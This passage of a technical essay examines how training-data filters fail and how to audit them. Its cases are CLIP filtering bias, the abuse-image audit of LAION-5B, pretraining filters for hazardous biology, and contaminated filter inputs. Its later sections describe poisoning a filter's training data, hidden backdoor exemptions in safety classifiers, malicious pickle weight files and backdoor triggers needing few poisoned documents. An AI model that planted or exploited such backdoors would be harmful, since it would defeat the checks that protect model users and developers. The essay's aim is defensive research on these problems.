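Pass rates differed widely by language. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% of the captions were in English, and 48% of those passed. If the sample as a whole passed at the average rate, only about 20% of the other captions passed, and filtering raised the English share to about 57%. Spanish, Dutch, French and other Western European languages had the next highest pass rates. Because LAION also used CLIP to filter its multilingual data, these gaps call into question that data's value for studying less common languages.

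Country domains and server locations showed a similar pattern, with lower pass rates for most non-Western countries. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the differences shrank and some non-Western countries had high pass rates. Language therefore seems to explain much of the geographic gap, though not all of it.

Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the CLIP filter much less often than captions naming other groups. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern with C4's blocklist of offensive words, but CLIP was never trained to detect offensive text. This may be because a person's sexuality usually isn't visible in a photo, so a caption that mentions it is harder to match to the image. Hong and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

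Because the keywords are English, it is fairer to compare their pass rates with the rate for English captions than with the overall average. Of the captions with "woman" or "women", 61% passed, which is twice the overall average, while 48% of English captions in general passed.

The analysis of faces was less favourable to women. Amazon's Rekognition software found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 sampled images. Of these, 42.1% more were labelled male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. The gap widened this much even though the pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points, roughly 29% for male faces and 25% for female faces. Among children and teenagers, female faces were more common and passed more often, but both patterns reversed above the age of 20.

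Hong and colleagues checked the gender result with a second method, comparing each face's CLIP embedding with those of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race. The gap was in the same direction but smaller. Of the 3,070 male-labelled images, 847 passed (28%), compared with 608 of the 2,444 female-labelled images (25%).

They call it "exclusion amplification" when a filter removes more of a group that was already scarce. Their figures for gender and language fit this description, but their figures for race mostly don't. Images labelled White made up 66.8% of the single-face images, yet they passed less often than images labelled Latino or Black. Only images labelled Asian had a lower pass rate. The labels are also less reliable for some groups. On test photos, the method identified race correctly 90.6% of the time overall but only 65% for Latina women.

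Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category of website, 20 percentage points above the next. Shops also did well, as did Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to one another. These sites rely on literal captions to help customers find what they want, which is probably why CLIP scores them highly. They also sell the images or worksheets that the filter keeps, so a filter designed to find images that match their captions ends up favouring copyrighted material. Hong and colleagues found unwatermarked pictures from stock photo sites and suspect that nobody had paid for a licence.

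The audit also accidentally tested another filter, a classifier that DataComp's developers had used to remove sexually explicit text before the CLIP step. Hong and colleagues categorized the source websites of about 400,000 pairs and read the captions of the 4,104 pairs from sites labelled as pornographic, violent or extremist. They found 211 sexually explicit captions that the classifier had missed, 11 of which also passed the CLIP filter.

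The 211 captions correspond to almost seven million when scaled up to 12.8 billion pairs. Hong and colleagues estimate that between 250,000 and 450,000 explicit captions would pass both filters. That range looks too narrow because it comes from only 11 examples. The standard calculation for a count that small gives roughly 180,000 to 630,000. Even the upper figure leaves out explicit captions in other languages and on ordinary websites, and it does not account for the images, which the team chose not to view.

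The changes in the data's make-up are well established, because Hong and colleagues ran the actual filter on the actual pool. The causes are less clear because, as they acknowledge, one group's images may come from websites with better alt text, and then even an unbiased filter would produce a gap. An auditor could investigate this by changing one word in a caption and rescoring the same image.

Wrongful removals are harder to identify because nobody has a list of the pairs that CLIP should have kept. The explicit captions are clear errors, since DataComp's developers had set out to remove them, but nobody can say with the same confidence that removing a particular family photo was a mistake. Hong and colleagues could therefore measure how the filter affected each group, but they could not calculate its error rate.

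### Searching LAION-5B for known images

LAION-5B has about 5.85 billion entries, each containing a caption, a link to an image rather than the image itself, and other metadata. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Before releasing the dataset, LAION used CLIP and a list of keywords to look for illegal content. It also trained a classifier to estimate the probability that each image was unsafe, which mainly meant sexually explicit, and published these estimates as tags. In its 2022 announcement, LAION warned that harmful content might remain even if users removed everything tagged as unsafe.

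Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began the search in September 2023 after an outsider raised concerns. He described the process to Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The first batch of suspicious links produced no matches, which isn't surprising given how rare the material was. The audit eventually confirmed 1,008 images, or about one in 5.8 million entries. By the rule of three, someone sampling at random would have to check about 17 million entries for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

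Checking every entry was not practical either. Thiel used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with a database of known abuse images. By default it accepts about five queries a second, so checking all 5.85 billion entries would take 37 years.

He therefore started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, fingerprints that change little when an image is resized or compressed. The service fetched each image, so the researchers never had to download or view the material, which would have been illegal for them. They sent matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff are allowed to view such images, to rule out false alarms. The team then used confirmed matches to help choose more entries to check.

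PhotoDNA can recognise only images already in its database. To look for others, the team ran a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and sent its highest-scoring results to the Canadian centre. The team also compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The search found 3,226 suspected instances in total, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

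The audit could detect the filter's errors because its reference set was independent of the filter. Child protection organisations had built their hash lists from years of reports and investigations unrelated to LAION. A match therefore counted as an error whatever score LAION's classifier had given the image. If Thiel had used that classifier to decide which images were harmful, every harmful image it missed would have counted as safe, and its measured recall would have been 100%.

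The filter did influence where Thiel looked, however. He told Hendrix that most of the confirmed images had an unsafe score above 90%, but that is partly because he started with the highest-scoring images, so it is weaker evidence that the classifier recognised them. LAION later ran a better test by comparing the whole dataset with hash lists. LAION (2024) reports that the overwhelming majority of the matches scored above 0.99 and that the lowest score was 0.95, although its own log includes 92 of Thiel's samples with scores below 0.95.

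If those figures are roughly right, LAION's classifier flagged the images as explicit reasonably well, and the failure came from how people used its scores. LAION tagged the flagged entries but left them in the dataset. According to Thiel, the developers of early Stable Diffusion models then trained on data that included them.

However, the classifier could not have separated the illegal images from legal pornography. LAION's later clean-up removed 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords. Even if these included every known match, only one in 29,000 removed entries would be a match. A classifier like this can shorten a search, but identifying the illegal images among those it flags still requires an independent list.

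Thiel thinks LAION could have removed all the known images during the original crawl if it had worked with a child safety organisation. He is less critical of its decision to publish the data. He suspects other image generators have the same problem to some degree, but outsiders could examine this one only because its developers had been open about the training data.

### The corrected release

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The Canadian centre and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and links. LAION had computed hashes for the images in its dataset in early 2023 to guard against people swapping in poisoned images, so it could compare the lists without opening any links.

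The comparison led LAION to remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. There were 1,129 matches with the Canadian list, 18 with the British list, and 1,714 with hashes supplied by Thiel. These add up to more than 2,236, presumably because some links matched more than one list.

Removing only those links would have created a new danger, because anyone who compared the new version with an old copy of LAION-5B still in circulation would have had a list of links to abuse images. For this reason, Thiel had doubted that anyone could clean the dataset safely. LAION solved this by removing millions of other entries at the same time. It published two versions.

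| Version | Unsafe score for removal | Entries removed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B research | Above 0.95, with suspicious keywords | 65 million |
| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | Above 0.45 | 176 million |

LAION gives the new total as 5,526,641,167 pairs, over 300 million fewer than in the original. LAION doesn't explain why the difference is so much larger than the removals it reports.

LAION now accepts that filters alone are "not reliable enough" to keep such material out of web-scale data, and recommends that other developers use hash lists. It also complains that it learned of Stanford's findings from a journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known about the problem for weeks or months. This is a fair criticism of how the audit was run, since the links stayed available in the meantime.

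### Material missing from the lists

The investigators could confirm an image only if it was in a database or if a classifier flagged it for someone qualified to judge it. Both methods could easily miss new abuse images and old ones that nobody had reported. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, so he couldn't test those images, though developers who had downloaded the dataset earlier may have trained on them. The Stanford report calls its count "inherently a significant undercount". Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30% to 50% higher, and that his gut feeling was two to five times what he had found.

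LAION disagrees, describing 2,236 as an upper bound and saying its comparison refutes claims of many thousands of links. The number is probably too high as an estimate of links that still worked in 2024, since many had gone dead. But it is not a convincing limit on how much abuse material the dataset ever pointed to, because LAION used cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies. A known image that someone had resized or saved again would not have matched.

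According to LAION's own figures, the Canadian and British lists together matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links it eventually removed. The other 1,089 or more matched only the hashes from Thiel, who had also used perceptual hashing and classifiers. Some of these may be false alarms, because outside experts had not validated all of his suspected images. Still, a developer who relied only on the two child protection organisations' exact hashes could have missed close to half of the removed links.

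In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported a similar problem in NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. Using image matching and manual review, its staff found nearly 680 images that they knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors, including more than 120 of identified or known victims (*Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*).

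That is about one image in a thousand, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B, though NudeNet is much smaller and was gathered partly from pornography websites. A random sample of 3,000 images would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. The website Academic Torrents had nevertheless offered the dataset since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 that the centre examined more closely, 13 had used the images themselves and 29 had used the classifier.

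Looking through the images might not have alerted those researchers, because it is often impossible to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 20. A match with a photo of an identified victim settles the question. The centre sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and the images it had identified are no longer available there. The centre did not search NudeNet for abuse material that it hadn't seen before.

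## Filters that remove hazardous knowledge before training

A filter for hazardous text has a narrower purpose than a quality filter, so its mistakes are easier to identify. Developers can also test it without inspecting its individual decisions. They can train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then test both on the hazardous subject and on other subjects. If the filter worked, the model trained on filtered data should do much worse on the hazardous subject and about as well on the others.

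In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this test on biology that could help someone make a weapon. To avoid working with truly dangerous text, they used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. Its biology part comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects and 66,360 papers on general biology, which gave the team labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep.

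### A blocklist and a classifier

The filter starts with a blocklist. The language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the hazard papers, then checked whether each term was relevant on its own. The team dropped terms that were also common in ordinary biology, leaving 6,178 terms. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. This rule kept 91.58% of the 410 million documents in the main training set without further checks. That set is a version of DCLM's dataset that DCLM's quality classifier had already filtered.

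A fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large encoder can then review the documents that the blocklist flags. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents, about a third of which were target content. They added about 60,000 web documents that Llama 3.3 had labelled. Because scientific papers look little like web pages, they also had a smaller Llama model rewrite many of the papers as articles, lectures and exams.

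The classifier scores a long document in chunks, and the pipeline removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. This very low threshold removed 4.96% of the documents for the final phase of training, which used a smaller set of more specialised text. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%, so the classifier rated most of the removed documents as more likely harmless than hazardous.

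The two main versions of the filter differ only in the final phase. The "strong" filter uses the blocklist alone throughout, and removed 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of the final set. The "weak" filter adds the classifier's review in the final phase, which restores some flagged documents. Running both stages over all the data would add 0.83% to the compute used to train a model, about half of it to generate synthetic examples for the classifier.

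### What the published precision and recall measure

O'Brien and colleagues report a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0% for the blocklist, but give neither figure for the classifier. Both blocklist figures depend heavily on how the team built the test set.

The test set had 30,330 documents. Most were WMDP papers or rewrites of them, and the blocklist's terms came from other papers in the same collection, so high recall on these is not very surprising. The other 7,664 were web documents that Llama had labeled. The team drew them from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist could not have missed any of them.

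The published numbers confirm this. Without the web documents, recall was 98.02%, or about 9,588 of 9,782 target documents. Adding the 1,027 web documents that Llama labelled as target content, and counting every one as caught, gives 10,615 of 10,809, which matches the reported 98.21%. Adding the web documents also lowers precision from 58.3% to 44.0%, because each of the 6,637 harmless ones counts as a false alarm. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites the 44% as an example of how imprecise hazard filters are, but a test set with fewer flagged web pages would have produced a higher figure.

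Llama's labels give a better estimate of the blocklist's precision on real data. Across the training and test sets, Llama labelled 74,865 flagged web documents and put 8,538 of them, or 11%, in the target class. If the team picked those documents at random, the blocklist removed roughly 4 million target documents from the main training set along with 30 million others. The true precision may be even lower, because the team prompted Llama to count borderline cases as target content. O'Brien and colleagues print examples of the removed documents, including a report on oil prices, an article about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying.

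Recall on real data remains unknown because the test set contains no web documents that the blocklist let through. Any hazardous documents it missed would be among those.

### Comparing the two models

O'Brien and colleagues instead relied mainly on the trained models. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, using the same settings but different data. For the models trained on filtered data, they repeated a few documents to make up for the text that the filter had removed.

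The team first had to fix the benchmark, because always picking the longest answer would get 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, when guessing should give 25%. They discarded 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a "cloze" version, in which the model is not shown the options together and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMLU is the academic exam that Li and colleagues also used, and the last column averages the MMLU score with scores on three tests of common sense and reading.

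| Training data | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering reduced the models' scores on the cloze questions to about the level of guessing, but on multiple choice it removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. With 868 questions, each multiple-choice score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from chance alone, so chance could explain the gap between the two filters but not the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models.

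A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed exam-style text, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model further on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

The filtered models might still have had the knowledge without showing it. Developers often train a finished model to suppress what it knows, and a little further training usually brings the knowledge back. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the hazard papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. An unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, soon returned to its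 original score. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid that protection, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* calls the protection from filtering resistance rather than robustness, because nobody expects it to hold against unlimited fine-tuning on good data. Filtering also offers little protection once the information is in the prompt. When shown an abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

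Slow relearning is good evidence, but not proof, that the knowledge was missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes rescaling the unfiltered model's weights without changing its answers. After the same fine-tuning, the rescaled model was 17.3 points less accurate than the original, even though both had started with the same knowledge.

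### How Anthropic chose its filter

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used paired models to choose between filters. They had no labelled examples of the weapons text they wanted to remove, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate labelled documents. A version without refusal training wrote the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions, and the ordinary version wrote the harmless ones by answering MMLU science questions.

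They tried six methods:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful content in its prompt, in two versions
- a comparison of how well an ordinary model and one specialised in harmful text predict each document
- a fastText classifier
- a search for the names of specific hazards.

The prompted Claude model did best on the synthetic documents, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The small fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and was far cheaper to run, so Chen and colleagues used it to scan the whole training set. They also tested two combinations, one that used the prompted Claude model as a second step and one that added the search for names.

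The filters ranked differently after pretraining than they had by F1 score. The combination with the prompted Claude model slightly increased the trained model's accuracy on WMDP instead of reducing it. The search for names had no consistent benefit. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that examples convey what counts as harmful better than a written definition does. An auditor who had looked only at F1 scores would have approved a filter that didn't work.

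Filtering with the small fine-tuned model at a threshold of 0.939 lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Scores on the general tests did not fall significantly at this threshold, though the mathematics results were noisy.

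The effect is smaller than in Deep Ignorance, but the unfiltered model also scored lower, so there was less room for a drop. The figure may slightly overstate the effect, because Chen and colleagues compared several filters and thresholds on WMDP and then reported the chosen one's result on the same benchmark. Testing on new questions would give a fairer estimate. They read samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched what they wanted to remove, which checks the filter's precision but not its recall. They left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

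### Later experiments and developers' reports

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, repeated the comparison with medicine as a harmless substitute for a hazardous subject. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. When they removed whole medical documents from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. When they instead removed individual medical words and phrases, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both effects grew with model size.

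A filter that judges whole documents can leave a hazardous passage inside an otherwise harmless document, and an audit that counts misses by the document would overlook it. A model can still learn from such passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from English web pages that occasionally quoted it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtering out medical text and also actively training the model away from it made the knowledge over 20 times harder to restore by fine-tuning than filtering alone did. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the paired design to models of protein sequences. Developers had already filtered biological training data, leaving some viral genomes out of the data for Evo 2, a genome model, and many viral proteins out of the data for ESM3-open,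 a protein model.

Developers of commercial models usually report much less. O'Brien and colleagues list several developers that mention filtering harmful content, and say that none explains precisely how it filtered, how much it removed or how it measured success. EleutherAI cites OpenAI's model card for its open-weight GPT-OSS models as an example. More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection AI removed sexual content and unnecessary personal data but left detection tailored to individual harms for later. The description gives no measurement of the effect of filtering, so readers cannot tell whether the filter works.

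### Estimating what the filter missed

A random sample of the documents that a hazard filter kept would contain almost no target content, so auditors usually estimate recall on real data by stratified sampling. They score every kept document, divide the documents into bands by score, and label a sample from each band. The estimated number of misses is the sum over the bands of N × k/n, where N is the number of documents in the band, n is the number labelled, and k is the number of labelled documents that are target content.

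An outsider could try this on Deep Ignorance, since its training data and filtering code are public. The blocklist let through about 375 million documents without scoring them, so the auditor would have to run a classifier over them. This would take roughly 2.4% of the compute of one training run, judging by how much ModernBERT used on the flagged documents.

Suppose the filter removed 4 million target documents and the auditor labels 3,000 of the kept ones. The results here are invented.

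| Score band | Documents kept | Labelled | Target content found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 million | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Middle | 24 million | 1,000 | 2 | 48,000 |
| Low | 350 million | 1,000 | 1 | 350,000 |

The total is 448,000 misses, so estimated recall is 4,000,000 out of 4,448,000, or 90%. But more than three quarters of those misses are extrapolated from a single sampled document. The estimate would be 98% without that document and 83% with one more like it. If the other two bands are taken as exact, a standard 95% interval for the rate in the low band gives a recall between 66% and 97%. Even if the auditor had found no misses in the low band sample, the band could still contain about a million, by the rule of three.

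The high band has 50 times the low band's rate of target content but contributes only a seventh as many misses, so an auditor shouldn't put a third of the labels there. If the rates in the table were correct, the best plan would put about 2,700 of the 3,000 labels in the low band, but its standard error would still be about 50% of the number of misses, hardly better than the 53% from a simple random sample. Stratification helps much more if the score ranks the misses well. If the low band's rate were one in 100,000, the best plan would have a standard error of 43%, against 111% for a simple random sample.

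Labelling mistakes can cause equally large errors. If an annotator model wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand, a low band with no misses will appear to contain 350,000. An expert therefore has to check every document flagged in that band, and preferably some of those labelled harmless.

The auditor can do better by dividing the low band further, using something other than the filter's own score. For example, O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text, so an auditor could put documents in other languages in a separate band and sample them more heavily. The filter's own score is least useful for finding content that the filter confidently misjudges, but a second classifier trained on different examples may rank that content higher.

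### Reasoning from the model back to the filter

O'Brien and colleagues didn't label a sample of the real training data, because of the work involved. They argue that their filters must have had sufficiently high recall, since the models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on WMDP. This is reasonable as a claim about average recall, because if large amounts of the relevant biology had passed the filter, the model should have learned some of it, as the unfiltered model did.

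Shilov and colleagues tested this link by varying how much a filter missed. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the content to remove, and let a chosen share of the Spanish stories through. The models' Spanish improved quickly when even a few stories passed. An auditor could plot performance against miss rate in this way and use the curve to estimate a filter's miss rate from a model's performance, although each point on the curve requires training another model. All the pretraining for Deep Ignorance ran under a contract worth $476,000, which gives an idea of the expense at that scale.

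Resistance to fine-tuning seems to be a poor substitute for that curve. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from Wikipedia with a weak filter, which dropped only articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. Although the strict filter removed much more text, restoring the lost knowledge took only slightly more fine-tuning, 92 million tokens compared with 85 million after the weak filter.

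A narrow class of documents can also pass the filter with little or no effect on the benchmark score. Suppose nine of the 868 questions concern one specialised technique, and the filter lets through everything written about it. If the model would otherwise have answered three of the nine correctly and now answers all nine correctly, its score rises by 0.7 points, less than half the standard error. If no question covers the technique, the score doesn't change. A poisoned document that passes the filter also leaves the score unchanged, unless a question triggers the planted behaviour.

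The model may also have been too weak to learn from the documents that passed the filter. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model answered 53% of the full set of WMDP biology questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scored 72%. Material too scarce for the first model to learn from might be enough for the second, so a developer can't assume that a filter tested on a small model will work as well on a larger one.

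A model can also score low on the hazard questions because it lacks the background to understand them. This might happen if a filter removed every biology textbook, even if it missed some of the most hazardous papers. Chen and colleagues therefore tested models on harmless chemistry and biology separately from other subjects.

When a filtered model still contains hazardous knowledge, researchers may be able to trace that knowledge to its source in the training data. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates how much each piece of training text contributed to a model's answers. Its developers fine-tuned a filtered Deep Ignorance model on a mixture that was 85% hazard papers, then removed the 10% of tokens that the software rated most influential and trained again. The model's error on the hazard questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% of tokens at random.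 Tracing an answer to a handful of missed documents among 400 million would be much harder.

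## When the filter's own training data or starting weights are contaminated

The hazard classifier in Deep Ignorance depends on other developers' work for its ModernBERT encoder, its WMDP papers and the Llama models that labelled and rewrote its training examples. Mistakes or deliberate tampering in any of these could carry over into the filter.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call deliberate contamination of a filter's training data a "meta poisoning attack". The attacker corrupts this data so that poison can later pass the filter and reach the main model. The paper classifies the attack as a form of filter degradation, which means tampering with a filter's development so that it becomes inaccurate or unreliable.

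### What a filter inherits

A filter's labelled examples largely determine which pages it scores highly, and developers often take those examples from elsewhere. Anyone who wrote a popular answer on ELI5, for example, may have helped define a good page for DCLM's classifier. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), the developers of an Arabic language model compared three quality classifiers with human labels. One agreed closely with the annotators, one moderately and one poorly, which shows how much the training setup can matter. A developer who downloaded the third classifier and had no human labels to check it against might never learn that it performed poorly.

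Bad labels can also be deliberate. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that a few mislabelled examples can create a hidden exemption in a safety classifier. Testing may never reveal such a backdoor.

An annotator model can pass on other traits to a filter besides its labelling errors. Banerjee and Aarne say that a model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that seem unrelated to that output, but only when both models derive from the same base model. A developer could therefore reduce this risk by choosing an annotator from a different model family than the filter, although this would not prevent ordinary labelling errors.

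Filters that start from the same pretrained encoder inherit its flaws. FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two from Nemotron-CC share an encoder, so a flaw in it could affect all three, and comparing their scores might not expose it. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes an image-text filter built on a multimodal language model and suggests that such filters may favour fluent, readable captions, which would be a mild example of an inherited preference.

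It is less clear how much tampering would survive the training that turns an encoder into a filter. Bowers and colleagues left contamination of the base model to later work. Some developers freeze the encoder and train only a small final layer, which would leave any tampering with the encoder in place.

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, measured how a filter's starting weights affected the models trained on the data it selected. They started their best image filter from OpenAI's CLIP weights and trained it further on 357 million image-text pairs with human-verified captions. Neither those pairs nor OpenAI's training data are public. When the team left out OpenAI's weights, models trained on the filtered data scored 67.4% instead of 67.8% on ImageNet, a standard test of identifying the object in a photo. Their average over 38 tests fell from 56.0% to 54.8%.

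The team also trained a filter from scratch on three publicly available caption collections, and it selected slightly better data than OpenAI's CLIP did. Models trained on the new filter's selections scored 59.1% on ImageNet, compared with 57.8% for those trained on CLIP's. Public data can be contaminated too, but auditors can inspect it. This result suggests that developers could drop some dependencies that outsiders can't inspect without losing much performance.

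### Weight files that can run code

The file that stores a filter's weights can also contain code that runs when the file is loaded. For years, developers usually saved models from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, in Python's pickle format, which can store almost any kind of object. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding the stored objects, and a step can import a function and call it. Ordinary model files use this to rebuild their arrays of numbers. The format itself doesn't restrict which functions a file can call, so loading a malicious file can run any command that the user's account is allowed to run, before the filter scores any documents.

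Safetensors, a newer format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, has no such steps. The file opens with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the rest is raw numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, without calling any function specified in the file. An attacker could still look for a bug in the loading program, but that would be a defect, whereas pickle calls functions by design.

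fastText's own format also consists of settings, a vocabulary and numbers. Confusingly, fastText models and older PyTorch models both tend to have names ending in ".bin", so an auditor can't tell from the name whether a file is safe to open. Recent versions of PyTorch accept only a restricted set of objects by default, though users can turn the restriction off. Some models also come with their own Python code, in which case a safe weight file offers little protection.

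Code that runs when these files are loaded matters to auditors partly because they open the files themselves. Such code could also alter the program that calculates the scores without changing the weights, so inspecting the weights would not reveal the change.

A safe file format such as safetensors is no evidence that a filter behaves safely, because a backdoor in the weights works just as well in that format. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes supply-chain attacks as a way to pass compromised models to everyone downstream. A digital signature can show who published a file, but the publisher may have trained the filter on contaminated data without knowing it.

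### Uncurated data in a filter's training set

A filter's training data can be contaminated without an attacker. Fang and colleagues began with 10 million image-text pairs from Conceptual 12M, a relatively clean collection, and gradually replaced all of them with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl. They trained a CLIP model on each mixture, used it to filter a separate pool of 128 million pairs, and trained a new model on the pairs it selected. For each mixture, they recorded the ImageNet scores of both the filter and the model trained on its selection.

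The filter's own score fell steadily as the share of unfiltered data in its training set grew. The score of the model trained on the data it selected dropped as soon as a small part of that training set was unfiltered, and from then on the selected data was only slightly better than unfiltered data. In the same paper, a model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 17.6% on ImageNet, while a model trained on data selected by a CLIP filter that had learned from Conceptual 12M scored 28.9%. A little contamination seems to have eliminated most of a gain of that size.

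An auditor who had checked only the filter's ImageNet score would have seen a slightly weaker model and might well have approved it. Fang and colleagues also found no correlation, across a range of CLIP models, between ImageNet accuracy and the quality of the data the models selected. One model filtered data as well as OpenAI's did, despite having about 30% lower ImageNet accuracy.

Fang and colleagues conclude that a filter's performance depends mainly on the quality of its training data, but they don't explain why ImageNet accuracy holds up so much better. A plausible reason is that the ImageNet test depends only on which of 1,000 labels gets the highest CLIP score for a given photo, whereas a filter compares CLIP scores across different photos and captions.

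A filter trained on clean data might score a product photo of a running shoe 0.30 with the caption "red running shoe" and 0.12 with "free shipping on all orders" (these numbers are invented). A threshold of 0.25 would keep the first pair and drop the second. CLIP's training raises the scores of images and captions that occur together, so a filter trained on raw web pairs could learn to associate product photos with shipping notices and score the second pair 0.27. It would still rank "running shoe" above "sandal", so it would answer correctly in an ImageNet test, but it would keep the useless pair.

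The experiment used only one clean collection and one contaminant, and 10 million pairs is a small training set next to OpenAI's 400 million. Fang and colleagues judged the selected datasets only by the models trained on them and did not report which pairs had changed. No one seems to have published a replication. Later researchers have mostly used the finished filter as a baseline, and it is the strongest one in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*.

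Clean training data also isn't enough to make a good filter. Fang and colleagues trained simpler classifiers to tell Conceptual 12M's images from ordinary web images. Models trained on the data these classifiers selected scored 20.3% or 21.8% on ImageNet, depending on the classifier, much closer to the score with no filtering than to the score with the CLIP filter. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) reports a similar problem with text. As filtering with a simple quality classifier became stricter, a language model's average accuracy on 13 tasks first rose and then fell, even though the amount of training data stayed the same.

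Text classifiers like DCLM's may cope better with accidental contamination, though. In the formula that Nait Saada and colleagues start from, an ideal classifier ranks documents by r, the ratio of their frequency among the positive examples to their frequency on the web. If a share ε of the positive examples is really random web text, the ratio becomes

r′ = (1 − ε)r + ε.

A document with a higher r also has a higher r′, so the ranking stays the same. With 20% contamination, the ratio for the geometry puzzles drops from 10 to 8.2, and the ratio for the recipes drops from 2 to 1.8. A pipeline that keeps the top 10% would keep the same documents, but one with a fixed threshold might not, because the scores shift. The contamination does little damage because the same web text also appears among the negative examples, where it largely cancels out. CLIP's training has no set of negative examples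 that could cancel the raw web pairs in this way.

A real classifier would do somewhat worse because it has to learn a weaker contrast from a limited number of examples. Deliberate contamination is more dangerous than random contamination because an attacker can concentrate it on one rare kind of document, which sharply raises that kind's ratio and barely changes the others. An auditor who has the labelled examples can look for kinds of text that are far more common there than on the web, and check where they came from.

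### How little poison is enough

Even a filter with clean training data and starting weights misses some poisoned documents, and whether that matters depends on how many it takes to make a model misbehave. To find out, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the standard runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to try to install a simple backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when a trigger appears.

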